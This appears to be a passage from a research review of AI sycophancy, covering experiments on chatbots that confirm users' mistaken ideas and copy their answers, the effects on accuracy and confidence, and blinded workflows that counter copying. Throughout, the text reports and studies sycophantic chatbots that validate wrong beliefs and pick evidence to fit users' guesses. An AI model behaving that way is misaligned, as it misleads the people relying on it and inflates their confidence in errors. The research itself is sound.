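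Each student worked on one program with a high-sycophancy chatbot, which had instructions to validate the user's beliefs, and on the other with a low-sycophancy chatbot, which did not. Both chatbots used the same model. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the misconceptions in each question and passed them to the chatbot answering it. The researchers varied the order of the chatbots and their pairing with the programs, and gave students 10 to 15 minutes per program.

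Students' improved programs averaged 49% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 5% with the high-sycophancy chatbot, on a scale where 0% is the original program and 100% is one with all four mistakes fixed. The 5% average is not distinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant.

The students brought similar proportions of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on their advice about equally often, but the high-sycophancy chatbot gave worse advice. One student asked it about a problem that the program didn't have. The chatbot agreed that the problem existed and supplied irrelevant code, and the student spent several rounds trying to make it run.

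Bo and colleagues classified 47% of the students' work with the high-sycophancy chatbot as over-reliance, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. These figures exaggerate the difference in how the students behaved, because the researchers counted over-reliance only when a chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student then acted on it. A chatbot that rarely confirms mistaken ideas gives students few chances to over-rely in this sense.

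Before and after using each chatbot, students rated how confident they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false. With the low-sycophancy chatbot, their confidence shifted toward the right answers, especially on statements they had initially got wrong. Their confidence didn't shift significantly with the high-sycophancy chatbot. The number of statements they judged correctly didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, so the low-sycophancy chatbot mainly changed how sure students were. The harm from sycophancy appeared smaller among frequent chatbot users, but 24 students are too few to be confident of this.

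In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy between the two chatbots. The paper sometimes reports this as 71% noticing no difference at all, but five of the 17 noticed some other difference, such as the tone or the depth of the explanations, and only 12 students (half) noticed nothing. On average, students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, but felt that the low-sycophancy chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and that they improved the program more with it. Some blamed their own questions for the other chatbot's poor advice.

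The low-sycophancy chatbot couldn't help students who rejected its corrections. One student believed that a model with only six input variables could not be overfitting (learning accidental details of its training data). The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored its suggested fix and later rated it as unreliable because it had insisted on the point.

The 44-point gap between the chatbots probably overstates the harm from ordinary sycophancy, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. One chatbot was told to agree, while the list of misconceptions made the other more corrective than a normal assistant. The researchers also asked students to begin with their own theories about what was wrong, which gave the high-sycophancy chatbot more mistakes to confirm. Because no student worked without a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

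### A sycophantic assistant can still help

A much larger experiment did include people working without AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including stock-market forecasts, investment choices and decisions about sharing money. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided either without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

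The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet on tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to it were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than people without AI. This small gain is roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile.

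The ordinary chatbot also drew people away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to it narrowed the gap in choices between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, so the extra agreement did influence people, but the gap was still not significantly wider than without AI.

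Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. Even so, copying could still have reduced the benefit. In the earlier example, the AI that copied half of its user's answers became less accurate but was still more accurate than the user, who could gain from it. An experiment that compares a sycophantic assistant with no assistant measures the assistant's net effect, including any loss from copying. To measure that loss separately, it would also have to test the same assistant without the user's view.

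The type of task may also explain why this result is more favourable than Bo and colleagues' result. A participant leaning toward sending "a substantial amount" of money gives the AI much less to copy than a physician with three named diagnoses or a student with a detailed theory. The ordinary chatbot's bias consisted mainly of favourable arguments and flattery, and it still raised opposing arguments fairly often, whereas the high-sycophancy chatbot in the programming study usually confirmed the mistake itself. The ordinary chatbot is also more realistic than the high-sycophancy one, since its sycophancy was about average among 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

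Sycophancy may do more damage when people have to look for evidence against their own idea. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* as evidence that using AI can strengthen confirmation bias in a task where people try to discover a hidden rule.

### When the advice is a number

Numerical estimates would allow a cleaner test, because researchers could measure exactly how far the AI had moved toward the user. No published experiment appears to have done this and also measured the accuracy of people's final estimates. One is under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to LaMontagne in *AI Sycophancy*. Its researchers, Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral, distinguish numerical sycophancy, where the AI shifts its answer toward the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, meaning flattery and reassurance. They vary both kinds in the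 AI's answers and, independently, how people interact with the AI. They plan to measure the effect on the quality of people's decisions, but have not yet announced results.

A related experiment shows how people weigh numerical advice that doesn't depend on their own estimate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people to forecast quantities for a fictional city, showed them numbers set in advance, and then asked for a final forecast. When participants saw forecasts from two AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and divided the rest between the two.

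These weights can illustrate what would happen if the advice did follow the user. Suppose a person gives a third of the weight to their own estimate and two thirds to a single AI's. The two estimates have independent errors, and the AI's error variance is half the person's:

| Estimate | Error variance (person alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| AI alone, blind | 0.50 |
| Person combined with the blind AI | 0.33 |
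| Person combined with an AI that has moved halfway toward them | 0.50 |

With a blind AI, the combination is more accurate than either party alone, and its weights, one third on the person's estimate and two thirds on the AI's, are the best possible. If the AI first moves halfway toward the person's estimate, that estimate gets two thirds of the total weight. The pair is then no more accurate than the blind AI, so complementarity disappears, although augmentation remains.

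How people respond to such an AI could change the result in either direction. If they accepted its blended number unchanged, the error variance would be 0.375. If they took the similar number as confirmation and kept their own estimate, the variance would be 1, and the AI would not have improved their accuracy. The forecasting game can't show which response is more likely, because its advice never depended on what a participant had said.

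### The comparison that is still missing

Many studies of complementarity compare a human-AI pair with both the person alone and the AI alone, but the AI usually doesn't see the person's answer. Among the experiments here in which it does, only the trial by Everett and colleagues has both baselines. Koyuturk and colleagues recorded the users' first rankings but didn't test an AI that hadn't seen them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people with and without a chatbot but didn't test the AI alone. Bo and colleagues measured neither baseline.

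Even the trial by Everett and colleagues can't isolate the loss of accuracy from copying, because it changed what the AI saw and what the physician saw at the same time. A better experiment would have every participant answer first, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would receive advice from an AI that had seen their answers, another would receive advice from the same AI when it had not seen them, and the third would revise alone. Since everyone would have answered before getting advice, differences in anchoring could not explain a gap between the first two groups. Scoring the AI's answers in both groups would show whether the advice itself had become worse.

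Such an experiment would need to be large. Everett and colleagues calculated that 225 cases would give them a good chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. The required number of cases grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a true difference of 3 points, the gap they observed, would take about 2,500 with a similar design.

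## How people respond to an assistant that agrees with them

An assistant that agrees with its user rarely changes the user's answer, but it can make the user more confident in it. A doctor who sees the AI repeat her diagnosis may skip a further test. The more often the AI would also have agreed with a mistake, the less its agreement should raise the user's confidence.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

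In the earlier example, the person is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the AI on 80%, with independent errors. Before the AI answers, the odds that the person is right are 70 to 30. An AI that hasn't seen the person's answer agrees with it 80% of the time when that answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, which makes them 280 to 30, a probability of about 90%.

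Now suppose the AI copies the person's answer on a random half of the questions. It agrees with 90% of the person's right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds that the person is right by only 1.5. The odds become 105 to 30, a probability of 78%. A user who doesn't know about the copying will still multiply by 4 and feel 90% sure, about 12 points too confident.

| Copying rate | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Justified confidence after agreement | Overconfidence of an unaware user | How often the AI disagrees |
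|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 90% | 0 points | 38% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 83% | 7 points | 28.5% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 78% | 12 points | 19% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 73% | 17 points | 9.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 70% | 20 points | 0% |

When the AI that copies half the time disagrees with the person, this is as strong a sign of error as when the blind AI disagrees. The copying AI disagrees with 10% of the person's right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, while the blind AI disagrees with 20% and 80%. The ratio is the same, so disagreement from either AI lowers the probability that the person is right from 70% to 37%.

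Disagreement does become rarer, though. At half copying, the AI confirms more of the person's mistakes than it disputes.

If the AI copies the user mainly when it is unsure, its disagreement becomes stronger evidence that the user is wrong. Suppose that on its own the AI would be right on 95% of one half of the questions and 65% of the other half, but it copies the user on all of the second half. It then disagrees only on questions from the first half, and when it does, the probability that the user is right falls to 11%. A user who suspects copying should therefore give less weight to the AI's agreement but still take its disagreement seriously.

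Copying makes agreement more misleading when it concerns something rare. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. If the AI copied the doctor's verdict just 5% of the time, two flags would raise it to only 46%, and if the AI copied half the time, to only 11%. False flags are so rare here that even a little copying accounts for most of the cases where both flag a healthy patient.

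### When people count shared evidence twice

The user who feels 90% sure is showing correlation neglect, because they treat the AI's answer as independent of their own. Amin and colleagues build this mistake into a model of how much an AI helps. They show that the gain from using it is a difference between two quantities:

gain = value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

A person can do worse with an AI than without it, even when its information is useful. This happens when the person's decisions fall short of an ideal user's by more than the ideal user would gain from the AI.

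In the study, a person and an AI each estimate a quantity from a shared pool of sources. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but combines the two as though all of the AI's information were new.

Suppose the quantity has a variance of 1, and the person and the AI are equally accurate, each with an expected squared error of 0.50 alone. The model then gives these results:

| Overlap | Value of the AI's information | Cost of misusing it | Person's error with the AI |
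|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.115 | 0.004 | 0.389 |
| 67% | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.481 |
| 90% | 0.013 | 0.046 | 0.533 |

As the AI's evidence overlaps more with the person's, the AI has less to add, and the person's judgment suffers more from counting shared evidence twice. At 90% overlap, the person with the AI does worse than either would alone.

The effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap. The researchers measure each party's strength by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error given the truth.

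- **Low overlap, below 50%.** Even a weak AI helps. The pair outperforms both parties until the AI becomes much stronger than the person, after which the AI does better alone. With 25% overlap in the example above, that happens once the AI is about 2.6 times as precise as the person.
- **Medium overlap.** A weak AI makes the person worse, because it mostly repeats what they know. A somewhat stronger one produces complementarity, and a stronger one still does better alone. With 67% overlap, complementarity exists only while the AI has between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's precision.
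- **High overlap.** Complementarity never occurs, and the better choice is always whichever party is stronger alone. In the example this range starts at 75% overlap, and it starts higher for people with more expertise.

An ideal user would gain from the AI in all three cases, so the harm comes entirely from how the person combines the estimates.

An assistant that moves toward its user's estimate adds to the overlap from shared sources. Suppose the overlap is 25% and the AI shifts halfway toward the user before answering. By the definition Amin and colleagues use, the overlap rises to 62.5%, because half of the report is now the user's own estimate and a quarter of the other half was already shared. The user's error after combining the two estimates rises from 0.39 to 0.43. Accepting the AI's report alone would give an error of 0.38, so the pair is no longer in the range where complementarity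 occurs.

This theory gives little indication of how strongly real people neglect overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* estimates this using ChatBench, a dataset of people answering test questions with and without a chatbot. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 points, yet they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people using it. Correcting people's trust in GPT-4o would have added about 2.6 points to their accuracy, but correcting their trust in the weaker Llama-3.1-8b would have added almost nothing.

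Distrust can partly make up for correlation neglect, since a person who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence it repeats. Suppose the user in the earlier example gives the AI's answer a quarter of its proper weight in log odds. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 4, and the user feels 77% sure, which is almost exactly right if the AI copies the user half the time.

But this user also gives too little weight to disagreement, and stays 62% sure when the evidence supports only 37%. General distrust reduces overconfidence but also leads people to miss corrections. Persuading people to trust the AI more would have the opposite effect, unless they also learned how much of its agreement only reflected their own view.

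### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

An assistant can also mislead its user without saying anything false, by choosing true examples that fit what the user believes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths imagine a user who forms a hypothesis, tells an AI about it and receives new evidence. The AI picks this evidence as though the hypothesis were true, but the user believes it comes from the world.

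In a simple example, a bag contains either 80% red or 80% blue marbles, and people's evidence so far makes "mostly red" 60% likely. Of 100 people, 60 guess red and 40 guess blue, and each tells the AI their guess. The AI then shows each person one marble, chosen as if that person's guess were correct.

Most of the people who guessed red see a red marble, and their average belief that the bag is mostly red rises from 60% to 74%. Among those who guessed blue, it falls to 39%. Both groups become more confident in their guesses, but the average belief across all 100 people stays at 60%, whatever the bag contains. Marbles drawn from the actual bag would have moved both groups toward the truth.

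Each person in this example applies Bayes' rule correctly to evidence they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Nobody is stubborn or looks for support for their guess. As the AI supplies more marbles, a person who keeps the same guess becomes almost certain of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. Many people first guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right. After the first two rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

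The researchers randomly varied how the AI chose the sequences. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a confirming AI might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Another version picked sequences of even numbers at random from a fixed list, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the AI chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
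|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the default chatbot, about 94% of participants failed to find the rule, yet confidence rose on average. Both results were close to those for the chatbot told to confirm participants' guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more here than flattery.

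The clearest difference in how often people found the rule was between random sequences and the default chatbot, at 24 points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions was only 6 points and could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that deliberate confirmation made people less likely to find the rule than deliberate contradiction did. It does show a large effect on confidence, including among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming AI and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

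Random sequences led to about twice as many discoveries as sequences chosen to contradict the user's guess. A contradicting sequence still depends on that guess, and 2-8-14, for example, doesn't rule out "increasing even numbers". A random sequence could rule out several narrow guesses at once. An assistant that always argues against its user may therefore be a poor substitute for one that ignores the user's guess.

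The random version had a list containing only sequences that fit the true rule, an advantage an assistant wouldn't have when answering a real question. The fall in confidence is also uncertain, since 16% of participants in the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Because nobody worked without an AI, the results don't show whether the default chatbot was worse than no help. The puzzle is also abstract, and people may hold political or personal beliefs more firmly than a guess about numbers.

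### Which assistants people like and trust

Most of the evidence suggests that people do not come to trust an assistant less because they notice it echoing them. If they did, this would partly correct their overconfidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts with friends, family or housemates, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a written story and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

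People who received sycophantic replies rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also reported 6% to 8% more trust in the AI's ability and up to 9% more trust in its integrity, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. In the live chats, they rated themselves 25% more in the right than people whose chatbot criticised them, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but the reply's agreement with them influenced their judgment just as much. A warm, informal tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt, so the influence came from what the reply said about their behaviour.

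Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". According to the 2025 preprint of the same study, they did so about as often as people whose chatbot disagreed with them. In one experiment with written stories, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as more objective. People who mistake agreement for impartial judgment are likely to give it too much weight, like the unaware user in the earlier example.

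There was no neutral chatbot, so these differences may arise because people liked the agreeable chatbot, disliked the critical one, or both. In the live chats, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is hard to design because readers often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) attempts one, with an AI that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

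Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared objective and sycophantic assistants with an ordinary chatbot, using GPT-5.4-mini for all of them. They told the "objective" assistant to judge claims on their merits and change its position only for good reasons, while staying respectful. They told one sycophantic assistant to be mildly agreeable and another to be strongly agreeable, and gave the baseline assistant no special instructions.

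All four assistants were about equally accurate on neutral test questions, at 53% to 54%. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective assistant ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic assistant 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

The researchers then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the assistants to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People rated the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.7 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic assistant. It averaged 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the baseline.

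People didn't rate either sycophantic assistant significantly better than the baseline, although the baseline was already fairly agreeable. On one set of questions, it matched users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a neutral assistant. In the programming study by Bo and colleagues, students also found the sycophantic chatbot no more helpful than the one that corrected them. People may penalise open disagreement more than they reward extra flattery.

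Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected the ratings in debates with no correct answer, so participants never saw the objective assistant's main advantage. Its low ratings therefore don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The instructions also changed how the assistants expressed themselves as well as how much they agreed, so an assistant that disagreed more warmly might have scored better.

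People changed their opinion in about 37% of the discussions, and this share didn't differ significantly between assistants. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective assistant and 4% of those with the baseline. This fits the idea that disagreement makes people less sure, but the overall difference between the four assistants was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

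In a second experiment, 198 other people drafted two emails, received feedback from one of the assistants and revised their drafts. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 with no information about which assistant had helped. Quality improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points in every group, and the final versions did not differ significantly between groups. Any real difference from the baseline was probably no larger than about 0.2 points. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were not measurably better.

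Even good criticism may do little to improve a complaint about late-night noise. The participants had also written their drafts before seeing the AI, and were working on wording more than on a question with a right answer. The result suggests that sycophancy does little harm in such tasks, but it is not evidence about cases where the user has made a wrong diagnosis.

### Can agreement earn trust for corrections?

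If people turn away from an assistant that contradicts them, they may also reject its help when they need it. This is the strongest reason to want some agreement. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue that an AI should agree with people where they are confident and focus on being right where they are unsure.

The argument depends on a model of when people accept advice. A person whose confidence is above some threshold always keeps their own answer. Below the threshold, they take the AI's answer with a probability equal to their trust in it, which is the share of their confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. If the AI disagrees with 14% of a person's confident answers, that person ignores its advice in 14% of the cases where they are unsure.

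In this model, an AI that agrees with a person's confident answers can improve their overall accuracy because they follow more of its advice when unsure. Suppose a person faces equal numbers of confident and unsure yes/no cases, and is right on 90% of the confident cases and 50% of the unsure ones. An AI with independent errors would be right on 95% and 90%, respectively. If it always gives its own answer, it agrees with the person on 86% of the confident cases, and the person reaches 84.4% accuracy on the unsure cases and 87% overall. If the AI instead agrees with every confident answer, the person follows all its advice on the unsure cases and reaches 90% overall.

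The model assumes that people never accept a correction when they are confident, so agreeing with them in those cases does not reduce accuracy. Their confident errors, 5% of all cases in this example, remain whatever the AI does. If they instead accepted 80% of the AI's correct challenges to their confident answers and 20% of its mistaken ones, they would reach nearly 91% accuracy with an AI that always gives its own answer, slightly more than with the one that agrees. If they accepted half of each kind, they would reach only 88%, and agreement would still be better. The case for agreement therefore depends on how well confident people can tell correct challenges from mistaken ones.

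Real people sometimes give up an answer they have committed to. In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues re-examined, clinicians whose first diagnosis was wrong switched to the AI's correct one in 16% to 81% of cases, depending on the study. Those figures don't separate confident clinicians from unsure ones, so they don't show how often the model's assumption holds.

Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that, under certain conditions, a single AI model faces a trade-off between matching people's confident judgments and being accurate where people are unsure. As agreement rises, each further gain reduces that accuracy more. The researchers therefore train two models, an aligned model that learns to predict people's answers where they are confident and a complementary model that learns the correct answers where people are unsure.

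For each new case, the system shows the person the answer from whichever model is more confident. It doesn't have to measure the person's confidence at that moment, because people tend to be confident in cases where the aligned model is confident. The researchers expect the largest benefit when confident people are usually right, when cases where people are confident and cases where they aren't are both common, and when the two models need to be very different.

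The system was tested on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. The test measured the accuracy of each AI alone and of a simulated person using it. The simulated person alone was right on 65.1% of the photographs.

| AI | AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
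| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two-model system | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 9%" is the two-model system's relative improvement over the standard model, a difference of 6 percentage points in joint accuracy. The gain over the best single model is about 4 points.

The two-model system achieved augmentation but not complementarity, because the AI alone was 7.5 points more accurate than the person using it. The AI was almost 13 points more accurate than the standard model, whose training the researchers had stopped early to leave room for human contributions. Some of the improvement in joint accuracy may therefore come from a better AI rather than from people trusting an AI that agreed with them. Comparing the system with a single model of the same overall accuracy would separate the two effects.

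Agreement without useful corrections lowered accuracy even in this favourable setting. With only the aligned model, joint accuracy was 60.7%, more than 4 percentage points below that of the person alone. The simulated person trusted this model because it agreed with them on easy cases, then followed its poor advice on the hard ones.

Nobody in the test received advice from these systems. The researchers simulated people's answers and confidence from 4,644 human labels of 500 images, then applied their own rule for when people accept advice, based on earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI that disagreed with them on cases they felt confident about. The trust ratings from Cheng and colleagues and from Naveed and Fain are also consistent with that rule, but neither study tested whether people who trusted an agreeable assistant were later more willing to accept a correction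 from it.

The simulation also counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure how agreement affects users' confidence. The aligned model learns to repeat people's confident judgments, including the wrong ones, so its agreement is almost worthless as evidence that they are right. A user who doesn't know this will feel surer of the mistakes the system leaves uncorrected and have less reason to check them another way.

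## Collecting the two judgments separately

The most direct way to stop the person and the AI from influencing each other is to collect both answers before either has seen the other's. In its strictest form, the workflow has four steps:

1. The person studies the case and writes down an answer, along with how confident they are in it.
2. The AI answers from the case alone, in a new conversation. It has no access to the person's notes or answer, to memories of earlier conversations, or to a profile of the user.
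3. The system locks both answers.
4. The person compares the two answers and settles any disagreement, or leaves that to a rule or a colleague.

The first step keeps the AI's mistakes out of the person's answer. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw a model's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors. The person also has to record their confidence at this point, because the AI's agreement may raise it later.

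The second step keeps the person's mistakes out of the AI's answer, including any that the AI could retrieve from memory.

Without the third step, a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis may sincerely believe that she was about to write it herself. This is called hindsight bias, and it makes people who have learned something bad at working out what they would have thought without it. Locked answers also let a hospital count opportunity, risk and error overlap for its own doctors and AI, once it knows the true outcomes of enough cases.

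Agreement at the fourth step is better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement from an AI that may have copied the person's answer. The person can then discuss the case with the AI as usual. The AI may drift toward their view during the discussion, but its blind answer stays on record.

### Why asking a model to ignore the user's view is weaker

Telling the model to disregard the user's notes may not stop it from copying them, though it would be more convenient than keeping them out of the conversation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI had a similar instruction but apparently still copied many of the physicians' answers.

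Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches using GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about cleaning, and always gave the models both sides' accounts in full, changing only the labels and the order. One version labelled the first flatmate's account "my side" and the second's "their side", and another reversed the labels. A model that judged only the content would side with the same flatmate each time.

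Both models instead tended to favour the user's account. The researchers measured this bias in log odds, where each extra point multiplies the odds of siding with an account by about 2.7. Labelling an account as the user's own raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.3 points on average. The model still favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 points when told to ignore who the user was or to answer as if it didn't know. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.9 points. Qwen's bias started at 16.1 points and stayed above 11 under every instruction.

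These instructions require a model to predict what it would have answered with less information, and models are bad at this. In a second test, Christian and Mazor asked models for yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed by 3.9 points on average between the two versions. When the researchers asked the model what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, the average difference from its answers to the version without them rose to 9.2 points. They then put a redacted version of the case into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that, but the difference was still 7.3 points.

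The instructions reduced the average differences between racial and gender groups, but they didn't reproduce the blind answers that a human-AI pair needs. A fresh copy of the model that receives only the redacted text doesn't have to predict its blind answer, because the removed information isn't in its input.

The person should see this blind answer directly, not through another model. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 the verdict of its blind copy and asked for a final decision, it accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. The user's identity therefore still had some influence on the final decision.

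Both models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and they answered in a single word without reasoning first. Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's misleading notes had almost no effect on how often Gemini 3 Pro listed the right diagnosis, so withholding the notes from such a model may help little. But withholding them works even if no one knows how easily a particular model is influenced.

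### A slanted description can carry the bias in

Even when the AI isn't told the user's opinion, that opinion can shape the description of the case it reads. A doctor who suspects reflux may write that the patient has a burning pain after meals and leave out that it also comes on when he climbs stairs. An AI that reads this summary may also suggest reflux, even though the doctor never told it their opinion.

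Wording can also reveal what the user meant to hide. When Christian and Mazor let the models write the redacted text themselves, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but 18% to 33% of its redactions kept pronouns that revealed gender. Qwen kept such pronouns in 65% to 78% of its redactions.

In the running example, the AI is right and the user wrong on 24% of questions. If the user's slanted descriptions led the AI to the same wrong answer on a fifth of those, oracle accuracy would fall from 94% to about 89%. Comparing blind and exposed answers would not detect this loss, because both would be based on the same description. A better test would be to give the AI the user's summary in one conversation and the original records in another.

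The AI should therefore work from original material where it exists, such as the test results or the full contract. When only the user has seen the patient or the site, they could fill in a standard form that covers the same facts whatever they suspect. This seems sensible, but none of the studies here tested it. The researchers usually supplied the case and gave the person and the AI the same text, so slanted descriptions are probably a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the experiments.

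### Who should answer first

A workflow can protect the person's judgment, the AI's, or both:

| Order | Person's first answer | AI's answer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Influenced by the AI | Blind | The person adopts the AI's mistakes |
| Person first, and the AI sees their answer | Independent | Exposed | The AI adopts the person's mistakes |
| Both sealed | Independent | Blind | The person ignores the AI's corrections |

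If the person and the AI each record an answer before seeing the other's, the order in which they answer doesn't matter. The outcome depends on whether people still use the AI's answer after committing to their own.

*Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise. The AI was an image classifier that never received the radiologists' answers, so the study compared "AI first" with "both sealed".

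Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and on 89% when they answered first. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% of the time if they answered first.

Because of this extra agreement, radiologists who saw the AI's output at once were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%) on findings that experts seldom dispute. Their overall accuracy was 91% against 90%, while the AI alone reached 94%. These totals are a poor measure of skill, because only 7% of the findings were present and marking everything absent would have scored 93%.

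Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI initially disagreed. Answering first protected them from some of the AI's mistakes, but it also kept them from benefiting much from its corrections.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, correctly diagnosed 57% of 82 difficult hormone disorders from the case alone, compared with 35% for junior specialists without help. In what the researchers call serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed every case, reviewed PULSE's answer and then diagnosed the case again. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start.

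Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in serial use and 45% to 62% in concurrent use. But the doctors who answered first ended up much closer to the AI. The correlation between their results and PULSE's ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for those who had its output from the start. Only one of the two, doctor or PULSE, was right in 6% to 15% of cases in serial use and 12% to 37% in concurrent use.

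Huang and colleagues' study is weak evidence for their conclusion that early access preserves independent judgment. The two groups were small, contained different people and differed in seniority, and the paper describes no random assignment. Fogliato and colleagues balanced their groups for experience, but their study was also very small, with 19 people.

The tasks could also explain why the results differ. The radiologists were doing familiar work and had little reason to reopen their findings. The junior specialists were diagnosing rare diseases and got most cases wrong at first. The researchers asked them for a second diagnosis of every case, and the specialists corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first answers. If this explanation is right, a sealed workflow should require the person to reconsider each disagreement instead of just displaying the AI's answer.

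No doctor in serial use was more accurate than PULSE alone. The best result in concurrent use was 62%, only four more cases than PULSE got right. Both AIs answered without seeing the person's answer, whatever the order, so the two studies can't show how much accuracy a pair gains from hiding it.

### Sending disagreements to a second person

Someone who has committed to an answer may not be the best judge of whether to abandon it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving that decision to someone else. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person's answer is final. On yes/no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person has to answer only when the first disagrees with the AI.

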